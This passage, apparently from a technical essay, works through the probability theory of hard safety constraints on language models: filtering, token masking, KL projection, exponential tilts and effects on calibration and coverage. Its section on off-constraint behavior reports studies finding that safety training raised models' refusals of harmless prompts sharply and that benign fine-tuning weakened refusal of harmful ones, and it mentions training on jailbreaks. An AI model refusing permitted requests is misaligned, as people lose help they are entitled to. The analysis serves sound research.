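# How hard safety constraints change the rest of a model's behavior

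## Conditioning, truncation and what can shift

A hard safety constraint is a rule that gives certain outputs of a trained model, or certain settings of its internal numbers, a probability of exactly zero, whereas a penalty only makes them rarer. Some constraints concern form (the output must be valid program code) and others concern harm (the output must not explain how to make a poison). In both cases the model's probabilities must still add up to one, so the probability removed from the forbidden outputs goes to the remaining ones. Enforcing the rule can therefore make a model more confident than its accuracy warrants, reduce some of its abilities, or change how it responds to requests that the rule's writers never had in mind. The *base model* is the model before the constraint is imposed.

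### Two kinds of learned distribution

Given a prompt and the text it has produced so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn. Together, these products form a distribution over all possible answers to the prompt. This distribution is too large to write down. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. The model specifies the distribution indirectly, through the probabilities it assigns to each next token.

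At the end of each step, the softmax function turns the network's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Because an exponential is never zero, the base model gives some probability to every possible text, including unwanted ones, and small probabilities add up over a long answer. In one of Aboulalaâ's illustrations, the implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step, so a text of 500 tokens almost certainly contains at least one.

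Probability can also attach to the network itself. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. Train the same network several times on the same data and the weights come out different each time, because training starts from random values. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses this fact to introduce Bayesian neural networks, which keep a whole distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Bayes' rule gives the distribution its form:

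P(weights | data) = P(data | weights) × P(weights) / P(data)

A setting of the weights is probable if it was plausible before training and fits the data well. The network predicts by averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by their probability. With millions of weights, nobody can compute that average exactly, so practitioners average over a sample of settings. An ordinary language model keeps only one setting after training.

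### Striking out an answer

Suppose a model is answering a medical exam question about which painkiller to give a patient, and a rule forbids it from recommending opioids. Four answers are possible.

| Answer | Base model | Morphine removed | Divided by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Paracetamol | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Naproxen | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Morphine (forbidden) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
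| Total | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

*Truncation* sets morphine to zero and leaves the other numbers where they were, which brings the total down to 0.80. *Renormalization* divides the survivors by 0.80 so that they sum to one again. Doing both amounts to *conditioning*: finding how likely each answer is, given that the answer is an allowed one. The allowed answers form the *safe set*, and the probability that the base model gives to the safe set is the *safe mass*, written A. The last column is the *filtered distribution*:

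filtered(y) = base(y) / A if y is in the safe set, and 0 if it is not

The division keeps the relative odds among allowed answers. Ibuprofen was five-thirds as likely as paracetamol before the ban and still is afterward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, treats this property as the main appeal of the distribution. Text generators routinely perform the same operation for reasons unrelated to safety. Top-k sampling, for example, deletes all but the k most likely tokens and rescales the rest.

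How much the absolute probabilities change depends on A, which varies by prompt. When A is 0.80, the probability of each surviving answer grows by a quarter, but the increase can be far larger. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on writing test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 attempts obeyed the required grammar. If that rate is accurate, the safe mass is 0.004, and conditioning would multiply the probability of each valid file by about 250. When a prompt almost never leads to a forbidden answer, A is close to 1 and the probabilities barely change.

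### Where to enforce the rule

The filtered distribution is easy to write down but harder to implement in a real model. Engineers can intervene in four places, but only some of these interventions reduce the probability of forbidden outputs to zero.

*Resampling* works on finished outputs. The base model writes a whole answer, a checker tests it against the rule, and the system discards any failure and starts over. Anything the checker rejects has probability zero, and the accepted answers follow the filtered distribution exactly. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) classes resampling as an exact method for that reason. The drawback is time, because each accepted answer takes 1/A attempts on average, or about 250 for the SQLite files.

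*Token masking* applies the rule as the answer is generated. At each step, the system removes every next token that would break the rule, rescales the probabilities of the others and draws one. This takes much less computation than resampling, but it produces a different distribution because it ignores the *completion probability*, the chance that the base model, continuing from a given prefix, ends with an allowed output. (Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues call this "expected future grammaticality", and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses "survival probability".) Conditioning would scale each candidate token's probability by its completion probability. Masking checks only whether an allowed ending exists, so a token that nearly always leads to a disallowed output is not made less likely relative to the other remaining tokens.

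Masking sets the probability of every token it removes to exactly zero, but the output may still break the rule if the system hits a length limit before the text reaches a valid ending (*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, 2026). Generation can also fail to end, as in Parys and colleagues' example of a text that keeps opening brackets.

One can also *restrict the weights*. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) defines the maximal safe set of weights as all weight settings that keep the network's output within an allowed region for every input in a specified region. The probability that training gives this set is the safe mass for weights. It is usually below one because, as Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues explain in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), weights normally follow bell-shaped distributions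 whose tails never reach zero, so the unsafe actions that extreme weights produce keep a little probability. Their method for controllers finds a box of weight values around the averages, proves that every network inside the box is safe, and rejects any sampled weights outside it. Unsafe actions then have exactly zero probability, but only for the starting states and the system that the proof covers.

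*Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on examples or rewards that favor allowed outputs. It needs no checker once training is over. But as Dymetman stresses, the fine-tuned model still gives every output some probability, including forbidden ones, because it ends in a softmax. Training may reduce morphine from one answer in five to one in a million, but this is still a penalty by the definition above.

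### Two directions of distance

To measure how far a constrained model has moved from the base model, or how close fine-tuning has come to the filtered distribution, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree. It is not symmetric, because each term is weighted by its probability under P, so an output that P never produces adds nothing to the sum. With the filtered distribution in the table as the target, we can compare two imperfect copies. The narrow copy always answers ibuprofen, while the leaky copy keeps the three allowed answers in proportion but recommends morphine one time in a hundred.

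Forward KL, written KL(target ‖ model), penalizes a model for missing outputs that the target produces. It is infinite for the narrow copy, which never produces paracetamol or naproxen, and about 0.01 for the leaky copy. Reverse KL, written KL(model ‖ target), penalizes a model for producing outputs that the target never produces. It is infinite for the leaky copy and 0.69 for the narrow copy. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes the forward direction as mass-covering and the reverse direction as mode-seeking, meaning that training on reverse KL tends to settle on a few of the target's likely outputs and neglect the rest.

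Many distributions give morphine zero probability, and KL divergence gives a reason to prefer one of them. *Posterior regularization* picks the distribution closest to the model's own among those that meet some stated constraints. If the constraint is an outright ban and KL(candidate ‖ base) measures closeness, the closest distribution is the filtered one.

### What to watch

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of the confidence figure: token probabilities, percentages that the model states in words, and behavior such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. Aboulalaâ observes that good calibration about which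 token comes next implies nothing about whether the resulting claim is true.

The two standard scores are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. ECE sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

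The painkiller example shows how a ban can hurt calibration. Suppose the base model is calibrated on questions of this type, so that ibuprofen is correct in 40% of them and morphine in 20%. After the ban, the model gives ibuprofen a probability of 50%, but ibuprofen is still correct in only 40% of cases. For the ibuprofen answers, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25. If instead morphine is never correct and the true shares of the other three are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same rescaling corrects a miscalibrated model. The effect on calibration therefore depends largely on whether a rule removes answers because they are false or because they are dangerous.

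ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. Both scores can be calculated only when answers can be marked right or wrong, which is rarely possible for open-ended writing. Developers seldom publish either score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

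*Capability* also needs two measures. Single-answer accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and it tests whether the model's answers remain diverse. A model that solves each of two problems in 30% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@256 of nearly 100%. If training then makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@256 falls to 50%. Kruszewski and colleagues use pass@1 and pass@256 for computer-checked proofs, where a user needs only one success among many attempts.

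*Safety tax* is the loss of general capability measured after safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) coined the term after safety training lowered reasoning models' scores on three benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as reasoning performance before safety training minus performance after, and counts the tax as zero if performance stays the same or improves.

*Off-constraint behavior* is what a model does on inputs, and in respects, that the constraint does not mention. The most familiar sign of a shift is the *false refusal*, in which a model declines or blocks a harmless request. Cui and colleagues, cited in *Blind Refusal* (2026), found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal across 32 leading models. This correlation is strong, but because it compares different models, it cannot establish that making a particular model safer would make it refuse more. *Blind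 Refusal* also argues that the usual tests define false refusal too narrowly because they leave out refusals to help people get around unjust or absurd rules.

### A narrow rule and shared machinery

The central difficulty is that people write a rule with a few outputs in mind, but the probability it frees goes to other outputs, and the weights it changes also affect the rest of the model's behavior. In the painkiller example, the ban freed 0.20 of probability, which was divided among the remaining answers according to how probable they already were, regardless of medical merit. Ibuprofen held half of the remaining probability, so it received half of what was freed. If the rule's writers had overlooked another dangerous answer, its probability would also have risen by a quarter.

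Resampling and token masking do damage only on prompts where forbidden outputs had some probability to begin with. Methods that act on the weights can affect other prompts too. Rejecting a weight setting because of one bad output also discards its predictions on every other input. In fine-tuning, the effects spread because of how a language model represents text. The network compresses each context into a list of numbers, and contexts with similar continuations get similar lists. As Aboulalaâ explains, what the model learns in one context therefore carries over to new contexts. The model could not generalize without this carryover, which also spreads the effects of safety training.

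Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much safety training can increase refusals of harmless prompts. They collected jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) that sometimes succeeded against two small Llama models, then trained each model on its own safe responses to them. On a standard test, the success rate of such attacks fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. Control runs on the same number of ordinary prompts changed that refusal rate by no more than about one percentage point, so the safety examples caused the jump, not fine-tuning itself. The size of the effect may differ in other models, since the study tested only two small ones from one family.

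Conversely, later training for an unrelated purpose can weaken safety behavior stored in a model's weights. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models further trained on harmless data and found that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

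## Theory: the closest distribution that obeys a hard constraint

When safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests, the cause could be the rule itself or the way training changes the weights to enforce it. Probability theory can isolate the effect of the rule by giving the smallest change to the model's output distribution, measured in KL divergence, that any exact enforcement of a ban must make. Resampling until an output is allowed makes exactly that change.

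### Why filtering changes the least

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated choosing among distributions that obey a constraint as a geometry problem. The permitted distributions form a region, and the *information projection* is the point in that region with the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution. The region must be convex, meaning that any blend of two distributions in it is also in it. A ban meets this condition because a blend of two models that never recommend morphine also never recommends it.

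For a ban, finding the projection takes only a little algebra. Let q be any distribution confined to the safe set. Inside the safe set, base(y) equals A × filtered(y), so

KL(q ‖ base) = the sum, over allowed y, of q(y) × log(q(y) / (A × filtered(y)))

= KL(q ‖ filtered) − log A

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. The filtered distribution is therefore the unique closest one, at a divergence of −log A. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give this proof for text in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, and *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) states the same result for models whose outputs are lists of real numbers.

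With natural logarithms and a safe mass of 0.80, the minimum divergence from the original model is 0.223. A model that picks evenly among the three allowed drugs has a divergence of 0.293, and one that always answers ibuprofen has a divergence of 0.916. In both cases, the excess over 0.223 is the model's divergence from the filtered distribution.

The opposite direction, KL(base ‖ q), is infinite for every q that obeys the ban, so it cannot rank the candidates.

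Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering leaves the model's knowledge undistorted among the allowed outputs, because it preserves their relative odds. This is correct for any two complete outputs, but not for groups of outputs when the ban removes more of one group than of another. For example, the odds of a non-opioid over an opioid were four to one before the ban, but are undefined afterward because the ban removes every opioid.

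### What a ban costs

As derived above, the smallest KL divergence a ban can produce is −log A. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same expression for a single step of token masking, with the probability of the permitted next tokens in place of A. It calls the total over a whole text the "projection tax", which stays small when the model already gives high probability to valid continuations.

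*Total variation distance* is easier to interpret. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Conditioning moves a total probability of 1 − A from the forbidden outputs to the allowed ones, so no event's probability can change by more than that. The probability of the forbidden set falls by the full amount, so the distance is exactly 1 − A.

| Safe mass A | Growth of each allowed output | KL divergence | Total variation |
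|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.001 times | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 (painkillers) | 1.25 times | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.004 (SQLite files) | 250 times | 5.52 | 0.996 |

Filtering gives the single closest distribution under KL divergence, but not under total variation. A system could instead leave every allowed answer's probability alone and replace each blocked answer with a fixed refusal message. The total variation would also be 1 − A, but the KL divergence would be larger because all the freed probability goes to one message. If the base model would have written that message one time in a thousand, and A is 0.80, the divergence is 1.07, compared with 0.223 for filtering. Calling filtering the smallest change therefore assumes that relative odds are what matter. A developer who would rather keep the other answers' absolute probabilities, and can tolerate more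 refusals, has a reason to choose the fixed message.

Neither distance shows which behaviors move. For that, let f be any score that an evaluator can assign to an answer, such as its length or whether it contains a warning. Let "safe" equal 1 for an allowed answer and 0 for a forbidden one, and let E stand for the average under the base model. The average of f under the filtered distribution is E[f × safe] / A. Subtracting the original average gives

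shift in f = E[f × safe] / A − E[f]

= (E[f × safe] − A × E[f]) / A

= Cov(f, safe) / A

The covariance, Cov, is positive when allowed answers tend to score higher on f than forbidden ones, and negative when they tend to score lower. Equivalently, the shift equals (1 − A) times the difference between the average of f among allowed answers and its average among forbidden ones, which is often easier to use.

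Ibuprofen and naproxen belong to a class of drugs that can damage the stomach lining, while paracetamol and morphine do not. Let f be 1 for a drug in that class and 0 otherwise. The base model recommends such a drug in 56% of answers and the filtered model in 70%. Dividing the covariance of 0.112 by 0.80 gives the shift of 0.14. The rule's writers were thinking about opioids, but their rule exposes more patients to the risk of stomach damage, even though it involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged.

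If a behavior is uncorrelated with safety, the constraint does not change its average. For example, if the base model adds a dosage warning to 60% of its answers whichever drug it names, the filtered model also adds one to 60%. The distribution around the average can still change. Suppose every forbidden answer is 100 words long, while half of the allowed answers have 50 words and half have 150. The average length is 100 words before and after the ban, but the ban removes all the 100-word answers.

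When A is close to 1, the constraint can barely change the rate of any behavior that an evaluator records as yes or no. At a safe mass of 0.999, the rate changes by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Scores without an upper limit, such as length, can change by more if the rare forbidden outputs are extreme enough. At the other end of the table, the SQLite files have a total variation of 0.996, which allows almost any change, so the covariance determines how much a behavior changes.

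The identity applies to one prompt at a time, which makes it easy to misuse on pooled data. Imagine a log in which medical prompts get long answers that often break a rule and cooking prompts get short answers that never do. Across the whole log, length and safety are correlated. But if long and short answers to the same medical prompt are equally likely to break the rule, filtering changes no prompt's average length. An evaluator who computed the covariance from the pooled log would predict a shift that does not occur, provided the system keeps resampling until each prompt has an answer. (The same algebra holds for a distribution over weights, with A as the probability of the safe weights and f as anything the network predicts.)

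### Constraints on averages

An outright ban is the extreme member of a larger family of constraints. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, wanted to teach a model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from few or no labeled examples. They knew something that the data did not spell out, namely that a sentence should contain at least one verb. Their framework lets a researcher write such knowledge as a limit on an average:

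the average of φ(y) under q must be at most b

Here φ is any feature of the output, and b is the limit. For the verb rule, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1. The closest distribution that respects the limit always has the same form, an *exponential tilt*:

q(y) = base(y) × exp(−λ × φ(y)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. λ is zero if the base model already satisfies the limit, and otherwise just large enough for the adjusted distribution to satisfy it.

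Suppose a hospital wants morphine in at most 5% of the painkiller answers. Let φ be 1 for morphine and 0 for the other drugs, so that its average is the probability of morphine. The solution has λ = 1.56, which multiplies morphine's weight by 0.21. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.475 for ibuprofen, 0.285 for paracetamol, 0.19 for naproxen and 0.05 for morphine. The other three drugs keep their relative odds, as they do under a ban. A limit of 1% requires λ = 3.21, and a limit of 0.1% requires λ = 5.52. Morphine's probability reaches zero only when λ is infinite, and the tilted distribution is then the same as the filtered one.

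A hard constraint is thus the special case in which the average violation must be zero. Since φ is never negative, its average can be zero only if forbidden outputs have zero probability. Any looser limit on the average allows individual violations. For example, a labeler that finds two verbs in a sentence half the time and none the other half satisfies the verb rule, because the average is one.

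Ganchev and colleagues constrained the average, rather than guaranteeing a verb in every sentence, because this made computation easier. Their labeler uses only neighboring words, so to guarantee a verb it would have to track, at every position, whether a verb occurred anywhere else in the sentence. Their training procedure alternates between projecting the model's current distribution onto the constraint and refitting the weights to the result. The refitted model may still violate the constraint on new sentences, so they also tried projecting again at prediction time, which sometimes improved results. Safety engineers face the same choice when they decide whether to keep a filter running after fine-tuning.

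Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, carried the idea over to distributions over models, including settings of weights. They start from the fact that Bayes' rule is itself the solution of a minimization problem. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimizes

KL(q ‖ prior) − the average, under q, of log P(data | weights)

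Their *regularized Bayesian inference* adds constraints on q to this problem, and the solution is again a tilt, now of the Bayesian posterior. To forbid a set of models outright, they define a feature that is 0 inside the allowed set and 1 outside it and require its average to be zero. The solution is then the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the prior already excludes the forbidden models. So if inference is exact, a hard constraint on weights gives the same distribution whether the unsafe settings are excluded before or after training on the data.

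Constraints that depend on the data are more flexible, and some produce distributions that Bayes' rule could not produce from any prior and likelihood. Zhu and colleagues warn that this flexibility can make the posterior inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the truth as data accumulate.

The older principle of maximum entropy is a special case of projection. Under this principle, a statistician who knows only some averages chooses the most spread-out distribution that matches them, which is the information projection of a uniform distribution. *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (Hu and Xing, 2023) explains that fitting a common class of models to data by maximum likelihood is the same problem in another form, with the observed averages as the constraints.

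### From a penalty to a ban

Since fine-tuned models can only make forbidden outputs rare, it matters whether a strong penalty approximates a ban. Presman and Xu (2022), in *Distance-to-Set Priors and Constrained Bayesian Inference*, studied this for continuous parameters. In place of a sharp boundary, their prior multiplies the probability of each parameter setting θ by

exp(−(ρ/2) × (distance from θ to the allowed set)²)

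The factor is 1 inside the allowed set and falls smoothly outside it, at a rate set by ρ. As ρ goes to infinity, the relaxed posterior converges in total variation to the posterior with the hard constraint. The probability of any yes-or-no behavior therefore converges too, and for a large enough ρ the covariance identity gives nearly the right shift. Their proofs assume that the allowed set is closed and convex, so they apply to a box of weight values but not to an irregularly shaped region.

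Convergence can be slow. For example, if a single weight follows a standard bell curve and must lie between −1 and 1, about 7.6% of the probability still lies outside that range when ρ = 100, and about 0.9% when ρ = 10,000. A hundredfold stronger penalty reduces the violations only about ninefold, because settings just beyond the boundary incur almost no penalty. The painkiller tilt converges much faster because it penalizes every violation equally, so each additional 2.3 in λ cuts the violations roughly tenfold.

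Presman and Xu also show that, at any finite ρ, the relaxed posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the unconstrained posterior among all distributions with the same average squared distance from the allowed set. A practitioner who doesn't know what value of ρ to choose can instead decide how far outside the set the parameters may lie on average, in the parameters' own units, and solve for the ρ that achieves it.

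For text, Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one in total variation and in forward KL as the penalty grows. The filtered distribution is therefore the ideal limit of reward training with a KL penalty. The reverse KL remains infinite at every finite penalty strength, as it was for the leaky copy in the painkiller example. So a strong penalty can reproduce a ban's side effects almost perfectly without guaranteeing that the banned output never appears.

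### A calibrated forecast after a ban

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each answer is correct exactly that often. If a rule forbids the third answer, filtering rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, but those answers are still correct in only 50% and 30% of cases.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer | 0.50 | 0.625 |
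| How often the top answer is correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.681 |
| Expected log score (lower is better) | 1.03 | infinite |
| Chance that one sampled answer is correct | 0.38 | 0.425 |
| Coverage with many samples | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The top answer's probability is now too high by 0.125 and the second's by 0.075. The Brier score in the table adds up the squared errors for all three answers. A calibrated forecast has the lowest expected score, and any other forecast's expected score is higher by the sum of its squared differences from the true frequencies. Here that sum is 0.125² + 0.075² + 0.2², or about 0.061. About two thirds comes from giving the forbidden answer zero probability, and the rest from inflating the other two.

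The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is infinite whenever the forbidden answer is correct, which happens in 20% of cases, so the expected score is infinite too. The score is designed to do this, because giving an answer zero probability means claiming that it cannot be correct, and no finite penalty suits a claim that is wrong this often.

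After the ban, a single sampled answer is correct more often, because the model no longer gives its least likely answer, which previously made up a fifth of its attempts. But coverage falls, because in a fifth of the cases no number of samples will include the correct answer. An evaluator who measured only pass@1 would miss this loss and conclude that the ban had improved the model.

The rule does more damage when it forbids the most likely answer. Banning the first answer instead of the third leaves the model 60% confident in an answer that is correct 30% of the time, and the expected Brier score rises to 1.00.

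### Facts and prohibitions

The same arithmetic can also improve a forecast, as in the painkiller example. If the probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the third answer is never correct and the other two are correct with frequencies 0.625 and 0.375, then the filtered probabilities exactly match the true frequencies. Filtering lowers the expected Brier score from 0.53 to 0.469. The log score improves by 0.223 in every case, because filtering multiplies the correct answer's probability by 1.25.

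A constraint is *informative* if it encodes a fact about the world that the model has not fully learned, and *prohibitive* if it forbids saying something that may be true. The same formula gives the filtered distribution in both cases, but whether accuracy and calibration improve or worsen depends mostly on which kind of constraint it is.

For informative constraints there is a theorem. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, prove that if the true distribution obeys the constraint, then

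KL(truth ‖ base) − KL(truth ‖ filtered) = −log A

For a true constraint, filtering moves the model closer to the truth by exactly −log A, however good or bad the base model was. This is also how far filtering moves the model from its base, the distance used earlier to measure the effect of a ban. Kim and colleagues use the equivalent result when they filter a fine-tuned model: if the goal is a distribution that obeys the rule, discarding the outputs that break it can only bring the model closer to that goal.

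Vieira and colleagues tested the theorem on a constraint that is true by construction. A tokenizer splits every text into tokens in one fixed way, so training data contain only that split. A language model nevertheless gives a little probability to hundreds of other splits of even a short phrase like "Hello, world". The researchers removed those splits from six models, three versions of GPT-2 and three of Llama, and measured how well the models then predicted two standard collections of English text. The number of bits needed to encode a text fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.8 and 2.0 bits per text, or about 1% at most. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 161.5 to 160.1 bits on one collection. The researchers calculated the new figures by adding an estimate of log A to the old ones, so the figures could only fall, and the experiment measured by how much. A reduction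 of 1.4 bits implies a safe mass of roughly 0.38, so more than half of the texts that this model would generate contain at least one split that the tokenizer would never produce.

Building such a constraint into a model before further training can also free the capacity the network would have used to learn the constraint, so that it can learn something else. When Vieira and colleagues fine-tuned two of the GPT-2 models with and without the constraint built in, the constrained versions predicted new text slightly better, as long as training did not hold them too close to the original model.

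Constraints based on accurate knowledge can also help when they are soft. *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) added prior knowledge to a Chinese–English translation model, including dictionary entries, such as *baigong* for the White House, and the typical length ratio of about 1.2 English words for each Chinese word. The method encoded this knowledge as a tilt toward translations that fit it instead of as strict limits, partly because no single limit suits sentences of every length. Translation quality improved significantly. Training also adjusted the weight of each piece of knowledge, so the result supports well-tuned preferences more than it supports hard rules.

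The guarantee for true constraints covers the log score and KL divergence, but not every measure of calibration. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to three answers, and the second is correct. Ruling out the third answer is justified, but it raises the probability of the first answer, which is wrong, from 0.50 to 0.83 and worsens the Brier score from 1.22 to 1.39. The correct answer also gains probability, but the wrong one gains five times as much. An informative constraint reliably improves calibration only if the base model's odds among the remaining answers are about right.

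Many safety rules forbid answers that are sometimes correct. A ban on poison recipes covers recipes that work, and a ban on opioid recommendations covers patients for whom morphine is the right drug. If the truth has any probability outside the safe set, KL(truth ‖ filtered) is infinite. The Brier score stays finite, so a ban can improve it or worsen it. In the three-answer example, suppose the third answer is correct with frequency t and the other two stay in the ratio of five to three. Forbidding the third answer improves the expected Brier score if t is below 0.10, which is half of the 0.20 that the model assigned, and worsens it if t is higher. A ban can therefore improve this score even when the forbidden answer is sometimes correct, as long as the model gave that answer more than twice its true probability.

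Whether a rule is informative can depend on the prompt. A grammar for SQLite files describes what the database program accepts, so a user who wants a working file loses nothing when the model follows it. A form that offers only "yes" and "no" provides no such information about the question, and it excludes the honest answer when that answer is "unknown".

### Beliefs and actions

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, reject the premise behind all of this, that a model's output probabilities are beliefs. They distinguish estimating a distribution from choosing a response. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good estimate gives heads a probability of 0.6. But a model whose task is to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible should answer heads every time. Its output probability for heads is then 1, and lowering it to 0.6 would make its guesses less accurate. In their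 view, calling this gap a calibration failure is a "category error".

On this account, the ban in the three-answer example removes one action from the model's policy without damaging the model's beliefs. The 0.625 is the probability that the policy recommends the first answer, not an estimate of how often that answer is correct. A doctor who may not prescribe morphine can still know when morphine would work best. The right standard for a restricted policy would be how well its recommendations turn out. By that standard, the 20% of cases with no correct option still count as a loss, but the inflated 0.625 does not.

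The reply is stronger for models trained to give good responses than for models trained only to predict text, since Wagner and Abend agree that the latter estimate a distribution. They note that even this distribution describes what people write, which can differ from what is true. Language models lean toward calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The perfectly calibrated base model in the example is therefore an idealization, and in practice a ban acts on probabilities that are already biased. Wagner and Abend also cite the widespread overconfidence of response-trained models as support for their account. This evidence fits, but a model that was bad at judging its own accuracy would show the same overconfidence.

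Their view also places an obligation on anyone who uses output probabilities as confidence scores, for example to decide which answers a person should review. For them, 0.625 is wrong by 0.125 whatever the model's designers intended. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state its probabilities in words or numbers. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but cite evidence that these are better calibrated than token probabilities.

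Stating probabilities separates a model's beliefs from its actions only if the constraint allows the statement. A rule against recommending morphine allows the sentence "morphine would be the best choice in about 20% of such cases, but I cannot recommend it". A filter that blocks every mention of morphine also blocks that sentence, so the model must either leave out a fifth of the cases or spread their probability over drugs that would not have been the best choice in those cases.

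## Theory: banning tokens one at a time

A system that discards whole disallowed answers samples from the filtered distribution. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) notes that most systems instead enforce constraints token by token. Token masking generally samples from a different distribution because it ignores the completion probability, which is the chance that a given prefix will lead to an allowed ending.

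### Two rules for the next token

Write h(prefix) for the completion probability. To sample from the filtered distribution one token at a time, a system must draw each next token v with probability

conditioned(v | prefix) = base(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

This is Bayes' rule applied to a single step. A token that raises the chance of an allowed ending becomes more likely, a token that lowers it becomes less likely, and a token that makes an allowed ending impossible gets probability zero. Over a whole answer, each h in a numerator cancels the same h in the next denominator, leaving the base probability of the answer divided by the safe mass A, which is h of the empty prefix. The product is therefore exactly the filtered distribution. *Attention Meets Reachability* identifies the rule as a Doob h-transform, which conditions a random process on a later event.

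Masking uses a simpler rule for the tokens it keeps:

masked(v | prefix) = base(v | prefix) / (total base probability of the tokens kept)

Masking keeps a token if at least one allowed ending is still reachable. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) describes masking as the Doob transform with h set to one for every token kept.

### Thirty-two strings

A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simplified it. A base model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The constraint allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so the safe mass is 17/32.

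If the string opens with 1, every continuation is allowed, so h is 1. If it opens with 0, the other four digits must all be 0, which happens one time in 16, so h is 1/16. The exact rule gives the two openings these probabilities:

opening 0: 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17

opening 1: 1/2 × 1 / (17/32) = 16/17

After an opening 1 the remaining digits are free, so the 16 strings share 16/17 equally. Every allowed string gets 1/17.

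The mask removes nothing at the first digit, because both 0 and 1 can still lead to an allowed string. Half of all outputs therefore start with 0. After a first 0, the mask removes 1 at each of the next four steps, so the output must be 00000.

| | Base model | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string that starts with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
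| Share of outputs that end in 1 | 50% | 47% | 25% |

All of the freed probability, 15/32, goes to 00000, and the other allowed strings gain nothing. The divergence from the filtered distribution is

KL(masked ‖ filtered) = 1/2 × log(17/2) + 16 × 1/32 × log(17/32) = 0.75

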